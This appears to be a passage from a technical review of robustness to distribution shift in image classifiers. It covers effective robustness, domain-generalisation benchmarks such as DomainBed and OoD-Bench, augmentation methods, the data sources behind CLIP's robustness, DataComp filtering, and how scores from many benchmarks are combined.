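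Wenzel and colleagues rejected the explanation that a vertical line only means the ID test is too easy to separate better networks from worse ones. If that were the cause, they argue, the same architectures should do best on the shifted images of every dataset with a vertical line, but the order looked largely random.

In that study, higher in-distribution accuracy never came with systematically lower out-of-distribution accuracy. This may depend on the starting models, which had all been trained on ImageNet's labels. Wortsman and colleagues did find such a trade-off when they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet.

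### What predicts accuracy under a shift?

Developers rarely have labelled images from the place where they will use a classifier, so they would like some other test that predicts how it will do there. Wenzel and colleagues compared several candidates, including accuracy on corrupted images and accuracy under adversarial attack. Since accurate networks tend to do well on all of these tests, they removed the effect of ID accuracy in three steps:

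1. For each pair of datasets, fit a line that predicts a network's OOD error from its ID error.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual OOD error, which leaves a residual r.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the candidate score A and r, and average it over all pairs.

In symbols,

r = OOD error − (a + b · ID error)

score(A) = Σ_i w_i · corr(A_i, r_i)

where i runs over the pairs and the weights w_i make each task count equally. The residual is close to effective robustness with its sign reversed, except that the line comes from the same networks under test and not from a separate set of baseline models.

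Before the adjustment, error on corrupted copies of the ID test images had an average correlation of 0.44 with OOD error, compared with 0.49 for ordinary ID error. After the adjustment, the correlation fell to 0.01, so testing on noise and blur had mostly measured ordinary accuracy again. Accuracy under adversarial attack didn't help predict OOD error either. Corruptions were somewhat more informative for networks trained on artificial images, such as clip art, and tested on real ones.

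The best predictor was accuracy on other shifted datasets from the same task, and it remained informative after the adjustment. For example, a network trained on Office-Home's art that will have to classify product photographs would be tested on clip art and everyday photographs. This result comes from only six tasks, because the four WILDS tasks have just one shifted test set each. The shifts within each of the six are also similar (a new style, a new camera location or a new car). A developer who expects a change of hospital should therefore look for test data from a third hospital, and can't assume that accuracy on drawings would be as good a predictor.

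Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was among the strongest predictors after the adjustment. Across these networks, it correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on ImageNet's shifted variants, so the team had almost no variation in robustness beyond ordinary accuracy to study. The team also had only one pretrained network per architecture, which leaves nine data points for anything measured before fine-tuning. The result shows that the ImageNet variants are a poor guide for choosing among standard models, but it is much weaker evidence about networks deliberately made robust, for example with DeepAugment.

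### Architectures and simple augmentation

DeiT, a transformer, had the highest average accuracy of the nine architectures on both ID and OOD images. This table shows how many points more accurate it was than a ResNet-50 on each task:

| Task | ID gain | OOD gain |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | +2.1 | +16.6 |
| Office-Home | +4.9 | +9.0 |
| DomainNet | +4.3 | +4.6 |
| iWildCam | +3.8 | +3.9 |
| Camelyon17 | +1.4 | +3.9 |
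| Terra Incognita | +4.9 | +3.7 |
| FMoW | +4.4 | +3.6 |
| SVIRO | +1.1 | +2.5 |
| VLCS | +1.9 | −0.3 |
| RxRx1 | −3.1 | −1.4 |

The advantage appears on eight of the ten tasks, though on Camelyon17 and FMoW it is within the margin of error. Its size is hard to predict. In-distribution accuracy was about two points higher on both PACS and VLCS, but out-of-distribution accuracy was almost 17 points higher on PACS, where the image style changes, and no higher on VLCS, where the photographs come from different collections.

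Architecture can't be credited with all of this. Wenzel and colleagues warn that the nine networks were also pretrained with different optimisers, schedules and augmentation, and sometimes on different data. DeiT's recipe, for example, includes heavy augmentation. The team also tried only four combinations of learning rate and training length per network, and did not repeat runs from different random starts. More pretraining data was clearly not enough by itself, because the standard Vision Transformer had learned from ImageNet's larger 21,000-class version and still did worse than DeiT on both kinds of images.

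Augmentation during fine-tuning helped more evenly across tasks. The team compared plain fine-tuning with the average of two methods, AugMix and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen simple changes to each picture. Augmentation generally raised accuracy, most on shifted images and when there were few training images, and its effect did not differ significantly between tasks. The best way to fine-tune depended on the amount of data. With full training sets, adjusting all the weights worked better than training only the last layer on most tasks. With ten pictures per class, training only the last layer was better on 40% of tasks.

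### Specialised training methods

Researchers have also designed training algorithms specifically for shifts between domains. CORAL pushes a network to produce features with the same mean and covariance in every training domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains it to produce features for which the same classifier is the best choice in each of those domains. The ordinary alternative, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the images from all the training domains and minimises the average error.

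Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, using the same networks, augmentation and number of tuning attempts for each. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% over DomainBed's seven tasks. CORAL, the best of the eight methods, averaged 67.2%, and the worst averaged 65.5%.

Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where the researchers compared them. On Office-Home it scored 67.5%, against the earlier record of 65.5%. The researchers suspect that their larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning were responsible, and acknowledge that the same changes might improve some specialised methods. At least some of the progress reported in earlier papers could therefore have come from comparisons with a weak baseline.

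A method can score about the same as ordinary training on average while doing better on some tasks and worse on others. Mixup, which blends pairs of images from different domains, gained 1.7 points on Terra Incognita and 1.5 on Office-Home, but lost 1.4 on PACS and 1.6 on DomainNet. Tests on only the first two datasets would have shown an improvement.

Much also depended on how the researchers chose the final model. Every method has settings, such as the learning rate, and a developer normally picks the settings that do best on validation images similar to the test images. Here such images aren't available, because the test domain is supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing (accuracy in per cent):

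| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training, seven tasks | Best specialised method, seven tasks | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Changing the rule for choosing settings moved the average for ordinary training by up to five points, while no method beat ordinary training by as much as one point on average under any rule. On Colored MNIST, IRM is almost 12 points better than ordinary training when settings are chosen using the test domain, but no better when they are chosen using validation images from the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept the test-domain rule as a valid benchmark. They conclude that a method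 is incomplete until its inventors also say how to choose its settings.

All of these figures are raw OOD accuracy. They show which method gives the best classifier on unfamiliar domains, but they don't separate effective robustness from better accuracy in general.

### Separating the task from the shift

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, separated the effect of the task from that of the shift by creating several shifts within the same dataset. They described each image by its label and one other attribute. In a simple dataset of coloured shapes, the label could be the shape and the other attribute the colour. Every combination was equally common in the test images, but the training images differed from this in one of three ways:

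- With a spurious correlation, the attribute goes together with the label. Most hearts are red, say, and most ellipses blue.
- With low-data drift, some values of the attribute are rare, so there are only a handful of red shapes.
- With an unseen data shift, some values are missing altogether.

The split follows from p(label) = Σ p(label | attribute) · p(attribute), summed over the values of the attribute. A spurious correlation changes p(label | attribute), and the other two shifts change p(attribute).

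"A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift" compared 19 methods by training more than 85,000 models on six datasets, four of simple objects plus Camelyon17 and iWildCam. The best method depended on the type of shift. CycleGAN did best under spurious correlations. It is an image generator that learns to change one attribute of a picture and leave the rest alone, for example by giving a tissue sample another hospital's staining. Pretraining on ImageNet did best under low-data drift.

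The best method also changed with the dataset when the shift stayed the same. When some attribute values were missing from training, pretraining did best on the simple objects. On Camelyon17, augmentation and a domain-matching method called DANN did better, and on iWildCam a transformer or even a very plain network without convolutions came first. Random colour changes were essential on two of the simple datasets but harmful on tissue slides, presumably because the colour of a stained cell carries information about it. The choice of label mattered too, since every method got a perfect score on the coloured shapes when the task was to name the colour and the unseen values were shapes.

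Wiles and colleagues concluded that the field had made progress over ordinary training, with the large gains coming from pretraining and augmentation. This is compatible with DomainBed's results, because every method on its five photographic and artistic tasks used both, including the ordinary baseline. The two studies also largely agree about specialised algorithms, which Wiles and colleagues found rarely did much better than simple augmentation. Both studies report accuracy on shifted images without adjusting for ID accuracy.

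Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, tried to measure the kind of shift in existing datasets. They considered features z that don't determine the right label, such as the background of a photograph, and wrote p for their distribution in training and q for their distribution in the test. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two sets (the region S). Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both (the region T) but go with different labels y:

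D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Correlation shift and diversity shift both lie between 0 and 1. To estimate them, the team trained a network to guess whether an image came from the training set or the test set, and compared the features it relied on. When they reversed the link between colour and digit in Colored MNIST, the estimates were 0.67 for correlation shift and 0.00 for diversity shift. When they added a new colour to the test images instead, correlation shift was 0.00 and diversity shift was 0.93. *Rethinking GA2Ms*, a paper from November 2026 on additive models, still distinguishes between the two shifts.

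Most datasets turned out to have mainly one kind of shift. The team compared ordinary training with 15 specialised methods on four datasets with diversity shift (PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17) and three with correlation shift (Colored MNIST, an altered set of celebrity portraits, and NICO, a set of animals and vehicles). A method earned +1 on a dataset if it beat ordinary training by more than the latter's standard error, and −1 if it fell short by more than that. No method had a positive total on both groups:

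| Method | Diversity shift, total | Diversity shift, average accuracy | Correlation shift, total | Correlation shift, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 70.5 | 0 | 63.1 |
| RSC | +2 | 71.1 | −1 | 61.4 |
| MMD | +2 | 69.7 | −1 | 68.5 |
| SagNet | +1 | 70.4 | −2 | 62.0 |
| VREx | −1 | 70.0 | +1 | 71.7 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | 68.9 | +1 | 63.7 |

Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that the methods specialise, but the totals are fragile. Ordinary training had a standard error of 0.0 on PACS, so SagNet earned a full point there for scoring 81.6% against ordinary training's 81.5%. MMD has a total of +2 under diversity shift but a lower average accuracy than ordinary training, because its accuracy was 4.3 percentage points lower on Terra Incognita. Under correlation shift, VREx and GroupDRO have positive totals only because of Colored MNIST. The team chose settings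 for that dataset using images from the test domain, which had also made IRM look better in DomainBed. On the portraits and on NICO, no method was far ahead of ordinary training. The results are good evidence that none of these methods works everywhere, but much weaker evidence that a developer could choose the right one by measuring the shift.

### The same augmentation on different images

DeepAugment did very well on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, applied it and four other augmentation methods to several sets of images. Two of the others are less familiar. PixMix mixes additional pictures into the training image, and StyleAug uses a second network to change its style. The table shows how many points each method gained over ordinary training, so that a positive number always means better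 results:

| Test | AugMix | RandAugment | PixMix | DeepAugment | StyleAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 0.0 | +2.5 | +7.9 | +12.7 | −6.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C | +15.3 | +10.9 | +20.0 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | +16.4 | +12.5 | +23.9 | −3.3 | −11.9 |
| PACS | +2.3 | +3.6 | −0.3 | −15.4 | +3.9 |
| Office-Home | +0.3 | −0.8 | −4.5 | −23.5 | −3.7 |

DeepAugment was the best of the five methods on ImageNet-C and the worst on CIFAR-10-C, although both tests use the same kinds of corruption. Its largest loss was on Office-Home, whose images are of ordinary size, so CIFAR-10's small images can't be the whole explanation. The scores cover only shifted images, so they don't show how much of each loss reflects lower accuracy on unshifted images.

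Yoo and Yoon propose that an augmentation method helps if some of its altered images stay close to the originals. Training on such images keeps a network's error low in a small region around each picture. They prove, under certain assumptions, that this leads to a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the error, and gives a tighter bound on errors under a distribution shift. Their measurements fit DeepAugment's results well. On CIFAR-100, DeepAugment produced almost no images close to the originals, and on ImageNet it produced about as many as AugMix.

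Other results in the table fit less well. AugMix produced just as many nearby images on ImageNet but gained nothing on ImageNet-C. It gained 8.9 points in Mintun and colleagues' comparison, so training details matter too. StyleAug produced almost no nearby images on either CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, yet it gained the most on PACS. Images in PACS differ in style, so resemblance between the training and test images could explain that gain. But images in Office-Home also differ in style, and StyleAug did worse there than ordinary training.

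AugMix and RandAugment, the two methods Wenzel and colleagues used, never lost more than a point on these five tests. DeepAugment had the largest gain on ImageNet-C, so a developer who chose by that test would have picked it and lost 23.5 points on Office-Home.

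## Do image-text models keep their robustness away from ImageNet?

Pretraining on captioned images improved robustness to ImageNet's natural shifts more than any augmentation method or specialised training algorithm. When OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, its zero-shot classifiers had the largest effective robustness reported until then. Whether the gain extends to other tasks depends on its cause, and researchers have tested several explanations.

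### How CLIP classifies without training on the task

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images from the web, in batches of 32,768. Training makes each image's embedding more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions in the batch.

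In zero-shot classification, CLIP gives each class k a probability, calculated from the image's embedding I and the embedding T_k of the class description:

p(k) = exp(s · cos(I, T_k)) / Σ_j exp(s · cos(I, T_j))

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, s is a scale that CLIP learned in training, and the sum is over all classes. Since the class embeddings are the same for every image, they act as the weights of a linear classifier. CLIP's text encoder produces these weights from the class names, whereas a linear probe learns them from labelled images.

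The wording of the class descriptions affects accuracy. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, so the name alone doesn't distinguish them. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, putting "A photo of a" before each name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and combining 80 different descriptions added another 3.5 points.

### The advantage on ImageNet's variants

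The table compares the largest zero-shot CLIP with EfficientNet-L2, one of the most accurate ImageNet models of the time (accuracy in per cent):

| Test set | EfficientNet-L2 | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.3 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 80.2 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 84.9 | 77.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.7 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 47.6 | 60.2 |
| ObjectNet | 68.5 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 88.0 | 95.3 |
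| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 67.7 | 95.2 |

CLIP scored 12 points lower on ImageNet but higher on five of the seven shifted sets. Zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the usual gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy across the seven shifted sets.

Some of CLIP's advantage on video frames comes from the labels. YTBB-Robust has a class called "person", which ImageNet lacks, so researchers count an ImageNet model's answer as "person" if the model picks baseball player, bridegroom or scuba diver. CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Writing new class descriptions for each test set raised CLIP's average effective robustness by five points, mostly through large gains on a few sets.

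Robustness also depends on how the classifier is built. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's features with 16 labelled ImageNet pictures per class is as accurate on ImageNet as the zero-shot classifier, but less accurate under the shifts.

### Uneven accuracy on other tasks

OpenAI compared zero-shot CLIP with a linear probe on an ordinary ResNet-50 across 27 datasets, and CLIP did better on 16. It was more than 20 points ahead on car models and food, but more than 10 points behind on flowers and aircraft.

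A comparison with a linear probe on CLIP's own features helps to explain the weak results. These are the accuracies of one large CLIP model, in per cent:

| Task | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes of food (Food-101) | 92.9 | 95.2 |
| Car models | 77.3 | 90.9 |
| Flower species | 78.7 | 99.2 |
| Aircraft models | 36.1 | 69.4 |
| Land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) | 59.9 | 98.2 |
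| German traffic signs | 50.3 | 92.5 |
| Tumours in tissue (PatchCamelyon) | 58.8 | 85.8 |
| Distance to the nearest car | 23.1 | 64.7 |

On satellite images, the features contain nearly all the information the task needs, but matching them to class descriptions doesn't recover it. The tissue task has two classes and the distance task four, so zero-shot CLIP's accuracy is close to chance on both. These figures measure accuracy rather than robustness, but low accuracy limits how useful CLIP's robustness can be, since a classifier near chance has little accuracy to preserve.

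The largest CLIP model classifies only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, while logistic regression on the raw pixels, a much simpler method, gets 92.5%. OpenAI's researchers searched the pretraining data and found almost no images resembling these digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix the underlying weakness of neural networks on unfamiliar images, and instead relies on training data so varied that few test images are unfamiliar.

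### Captions or training images?

CLIP differed from earlier ImageNet models in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the choice of those images, the captions, the text descriptions used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to match images with their captions.

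Taori and colleagues' experiments with subsets of ImageNet had already suggested that the number of training images alone does not explain CLIP's robustness. To test the effect of captions, the team needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from the photo site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained one network to match these images with their captions and another to predict the ordinary labels. Both had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

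A second experiment kept the images from YFCC-15M but removed nearly all the language. The dataset has about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, and CLIP models trained on it are more robust than ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues took a network trained on these photographs without captions, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. They used the text only to search for class names and did not use a language model.

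| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images first, then class labels found by text search | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, so captions weren't necessary for it. The team tried more than a hundred combinations of class names and descriptions. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses did the same. Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet's images alone gave little or no effective robustness.

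This is strong evidence that the robustness came from the training images. Captions helped indirectly, because they let OpenAI use a huge and varied collection of images without labeling them. The team credited the images' diversity, but it compared only two sources, so the experiments don't establish which property of the images matters.

### Different sources help with different shifts

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, extended the comparison to six sources of captioned images, with between five and 15 million pairs from each. They trained CLIP models on each source separately. On ImageNet-V2, all six gave the same line, but on the other shifts they differed:

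- Pictures from Shutterstock, a stock-photo site, gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch.
- RedCaps, which consists mostly of photographs from the discussion site Reddit, gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet.
- Shutterstock and two general web collections (LAION and Conceptual Captions) were clearly ahead on ImageNet-R.

No source was best throughout, and careful curation was no guarantee, since images from Wikipedia didn't always beat sources with hardly any filtering.

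Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The models fell on a line between those of the two sources, so mixing did not combine the sources' strengths. Training on all 30 million pairs put the models on much the same line. Varying the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's position to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, had the same effect as mixing the data.

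This counts against the idea that diversity alone makes a model robust. A mixture of YFCC and LAION is more diverse than either source, but a model trained on it is less robust than one trained on the better source alone. The models were small by current standards, and a mixture can still be worth using for its accuracy. But these results suggest that a source improves robustness to a particular shift when it contains images relevant to that shift.

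OpenAI's researchers had seen something similar on other tasks when they trained the same network on YFCC and on an equally large part of CLIP's own data. The average zero-shot scores were almost identical (29.6% and 30.0%), but the YFCC model was much better at recognising birds (19.9% against 4.5%) and flowers (48.6% against 21.7%), and worse at recognising cars (3.8% against 10.9%). Photographers often take pictures of birds and flowers, so YFCC probably has more of them.

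### Had CLIP already seen similar images?

If relevant images matter so much, CLIP's robustness might come from training on near-copies of the test images. OpenAI's researchers searched for duplicates in 35 test sets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. They estimated that duplicates raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any one set. Duplicates therefore explain very little, but training images can resemble test images without being copies.

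Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined this question using LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. They measured how alike two images are by the cosine similarity of their embeddings in an existing CLIP model. CLIP classified 35% of ImageNet-Sketch images correctly when LAION contained no similar images, and up to 69% when it contained duplicates. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch has near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

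That is only a correlation, because unusual sketches may be harder anyway. The team therefore removed similar images and retrained CLIP:

1. For each test image t, find its highest similarity to any ImageNet training image, and call it s(t).
2. Delete every LAION image whose similarity to t is greater than s(t).
3. Train a new CLIP model on what remains.

The remaining images are no closer to the test set than ImageNet's are. If similarity explained CLIP's advantage, the new model should have lost most of it. Its accuracy fell slightly on some test sets but stayed high overall. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that other properties of the data must also help.

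The experiment makes near-copies an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't remove all drawings. A drawing of a bus can stay in the training set if, for every test sketch, some ImageNet picture is at least as close. The new model could therefore still have learned from many LAION drawings what drawn objects look like in general. Testing this would require removing the whole style from the training data.

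### Which test set is in-distribution for CLIP?

Nearly all the results on CLIP's effective robustness use ImageNet as the ID test set, but CLIP's training images didn't come from ImageNet. It therefore lacks the advantage of models trained on ImageNet, and its accuracy there is low for a model of its quality. Because the line predicts OOD accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, its prediction for CLIP is also low, which could account for part of CLIP's apparent robustness.

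Shi and colleagues found that the choice of reference test set can reverse which models look more robust. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models looked more robust when the horizontal axis showed ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it showed accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

Their answer was to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once, so that the baseline is a plane instead of a line:

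β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f))

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets, and regression supplies w_x, w_y and b. YFCC and LAION have no class labels, so the team made test sets for them by searching captions for ImageNet class names. They fitted the baseline to models trained on ImageNet, on the captioned images and on mixtures of the two. The table gives the average effective robustness for ImageNet and LAION, in points:

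| Shifted test set | ImageNet models, one ID set | LAION models, one ID set | ImageNet models, two ID sets | LAION models, two ID sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | −1.2 | +1.4 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | −9.5 | +9.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −7.6 | +8.7 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | −1.9 | +4.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| Average | −5.1 | +6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An 11-point difference between the two groups disappeared, and the YFCC models' average effective robustness fell from 2.6 points to 0.8. The same correction also works for models trained without captions. Ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet had seemed 2.6 points more robust than expected on variants of CIFAR-10, but this fell to almost zero with two ID sets.

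Values near zero are partly to be expected, since the team fitted the plane to the same models they measured. The quality of the fit is better evidence. On ImageNet-R, a single ID accuracy explained only 22% of the variation among the ImageNet and LAION models, while the two together explained 98%. The team also tested LAION models that other researchers had trained and that had not been used in the fit. These models' average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

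Whether this means that CLIP isn't robust depends on what one wants to know. LAION contains many drawings, so the LAION test set may contain some too. A model that has learned to recognise drawings would then get a higher LAION accuracy, and the plane would predict a higher score on sketches. That correction is right for someone asking whether CLIP's training method generalises better than its data would suggest. The answer here seems to be no, which agrees with Fang and colleagues. A developer who needs a classifier for both photographs and drawings still benefits from CLIP, whatever the cause.

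Outsiders also can't apply the method to OpenAI's own CLIP or to other models with private data, because it needs a test set from each model's training data.

If robustness comes from relevant training images, it should be weaker on tasks that web images cover poorly. Consistent with this, Ramanujan and colleagues found that CLIP had no advantage on iWildCam over networks pretrained on ImageNet.

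### Altered images and other parts of the world

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared zero-shot CLIP with standard ImageNet models on a benchmark that went beyond natural shifts. CLIP had more effective robustness on all the natural shifts, but it was generally no more robust than the standard models on the other tests.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested nine everyday alterations, such as JPEG compression and changes in brightness, on two tasks. They compared a zero-shot CLIP classifier with a linear probe on DINOv2, a Meta encoder trained on 142 million images without captions. The table shows four of the nine alterations, with accuracy in per cent and losses in points:

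| | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, Food-101 | DINOv2, ImageNet | DINOv2, Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 68.4 | 92.0 | 86.6 | 94.1 |
| JPEG compression | −3.3 | −4.6 | −2.0 | −2.9 |
| Defocus blur | −8.3 | −10.3 | −4.4 | −7.1 |
| Frost | −7.0 | −12.7 | −3.0 | −9.1 |
| Glass blur | −9.4 | −9.1 | −3.7 | −6.8 |
| Average over all nine | −4.5 | −6.1 | −1.9 | −4.8 |

Both classifiers lost more accuracy on Food-101 than on ImageNet, even though they started with higher accuracy on Food-101. CLIP's errors rose by about three quarters on Food-101 but only by about a seventh on ImageNet. A small loss on ImageNet therefore doesn't reliably predict the loss on another task, even for the same model and the same alterations. The loss may be larger on Food-101 because dishes differ in fine details that blur and frost hide.

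The table can't settle whether CLIP or DINOv2 is the more robust encoder, because the DINOv2 model is larger and its classifier learned from labelled images. Liu and colleagues also compared the encoders directly, by measuring how far an image's embedding moves when the image is altered. They took the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all the altered versions:

r = min over c of max over k of ‖f(P(x, k)) − c‖

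P(x, k) is image x altered with strength k, f is the encoder, and c is the centre of the ball. The radius is 0 if the alteration changes nothing and can't exceed 1. Accuracy on altered images fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. When CLIP and DINOv2 models had the same size and architecture, which was steadier depended on the alteration. DINOv2's radius was less than half of CLIP's under JPEG compression (0.038 against 0.084) but larger under defocus blur (0.146 against 0.108). Larger CLIP models were generally less steady, while larger DINOv2 models were generally steadier, so size alone doesn't explain robustness here either.

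Everyday objects look different from one country or household to the next, which is another shift that ImageNet's variants barely cover. Gadre and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on their web data handled geographic diversity better than ImageNet models did, but not as well as models fine-tuned on images curated for diversity.

### Is the best training set for ImageNet also the best for other tasks?

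The choice of training images can greatly affect a model's accuracy. The DataComp contest trained the same CLIP architecture with the same amount of computation on different datasets. The model reached 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet with LAION's 400 million images, 73.1% with LAION's 2.3 billion, and 79.2% with 1.4 billion images filtered from DataComp's own pool.

They tried several filters. The CLIP-score filter keeps the 30% of pairs whose image and caption an existing CLIP model rates as most similar. The image filter keeps images that resemble ImageNet's training pictures, and the text filter keeps captions that mention ImageNet classes. These are the results for a pool of 1.28 billion pairs, in per cent:

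| Filter | ImageNet | Six ImageNet shifts | VTAB tasks | Mean of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 37.8 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| Text | 56.1 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 46.6 |
| Image | 57.2 | 45.4 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| LAION's method | 55.3 | 45.3 | 51.0 | 50.1 |
| CLIP score | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| Image and CLIP score together | 63.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 53.7 |

The last filter is best on both ImageNet and the 38-task mean, and it is also best on both with the largest pool, which has 12.8 billion pairs. With the smallest pool, the CLIP-score filter alone is best on both. With 128 million pairs, the combined filter beats the CLIP-score filter by 2.4 points on ImageNet but only ties with it on the mean. In each case, the best filter on ImageNet was also best, or tied for best, on the mean.

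The two rankings differ more below first place. The image filter and the CLIP-score filter are only 0.6 points apart on ImageNet but 5.3 apart on the mean. LAION's method does worse than the text filter on ImageNet but 3.5 points better on the mean. Gadre and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between ImageNet accuracy and the mean, but their models range from 2.5% to 79.2% on ImageNet. A high correlation over such a wide range is little help in comparing two models that are close together. For some individual datasets, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was negative.

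The 38 tasks also include ImageNet and its six shifts. With 1.28 billion pairs, adding the image filter to the CLIP-score filter raised the mean by 0.8 points. Gains on those seven test sets account for about 0.7 of the 0.8 points, so the other 31 tasks improved by only about 0.2 points on average. With the largest pool, those 31 tasks improved by about one point on average, by the same calculation, compared with 2.8 points on ImageNet.

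## How are scores from many test sets combined into one number?

DataComp averages scores over 38 tasks, which is one of many ways to combine results into one number. Any such rule determines how many points a model must gain on one test set to make up for a point lost on another. Different models can therefore rank first under different rules, even when the rules are applied to the same results.

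Three invented models, unrelated to the earlier Models A and B, show how far apart the rules can be (accuracy in per cent):

| Model | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 66 | 64 | 62 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 55 | 98 |

These are the results under five common rules:

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (1/n) · Σ s_j | 60.0 | 58.0 | 60.75 | C |
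| Geometric mean | (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_n)^(1/n) | 60.0 | 56.9 | 57.3 | A |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | (1/n) · Σ r_j | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | B |
| Win rate | Share of comparisons with other models won | 50% | 75% | 25% | B |
| Worst test set | min s_j | 60 | 40 | 40 | A |

Here s_j is a model's score on set j, r_j is its rank there, and n is the number of sets.

### Averages of scores

The arithmetic mean estimates how well a model would do on a test set picked at random from the same source as the suite. Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, made this explicit for VTAB. They define a method's score as its expected performance over a distribution P of tasks:

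score(f) = E_{T∼P} [performance of f on task T]

P covers the tasks that a person can solve by looking at an image. New tasks are expensive to collect, so the team picked 19 by hand and averaged the accuracies. The average depends on that selection and on the assumption that a percentage point is worth the same on every task. In the example, C trails A by 20, 10 and 5 points on three sets but leads by 38 on the last, so C has the higher average.

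Zhai and colleagues also tried more complex rules, but they kept the plain mean because the relative performance of their 18 methods didn't change. However, those methods had widely different averages. For example, training from scratch averaged 42.1%, while ordinary pretraining with all of ImageNet's labels averaged 65.6%. The choice of rule matters more when models have similar averages but their scores vary across test sets.

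A mean of group means averages within each group of test sets first and then across the groups:

(1/G) · Σ_g [(1/n_g) · Σ_{j in g} s_j]

DomainBed averages scores within each group of test sets and then across groups, so each set in group g has weight 1/(G·n_g), where G is the number of groups and n_g is the number of sets in group g. This stops a large family of similar test sets from dominating the score. VTAB weights all 19 tasks equally, so its eight structured tasks make up 42% of the score and its four satellite and medical tasks 21%. These weights matter because different groups can rank models differently. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), ranking models by the structured tasks alone gives a rank correlation of only about 0.7 with the full VTAB ranking.

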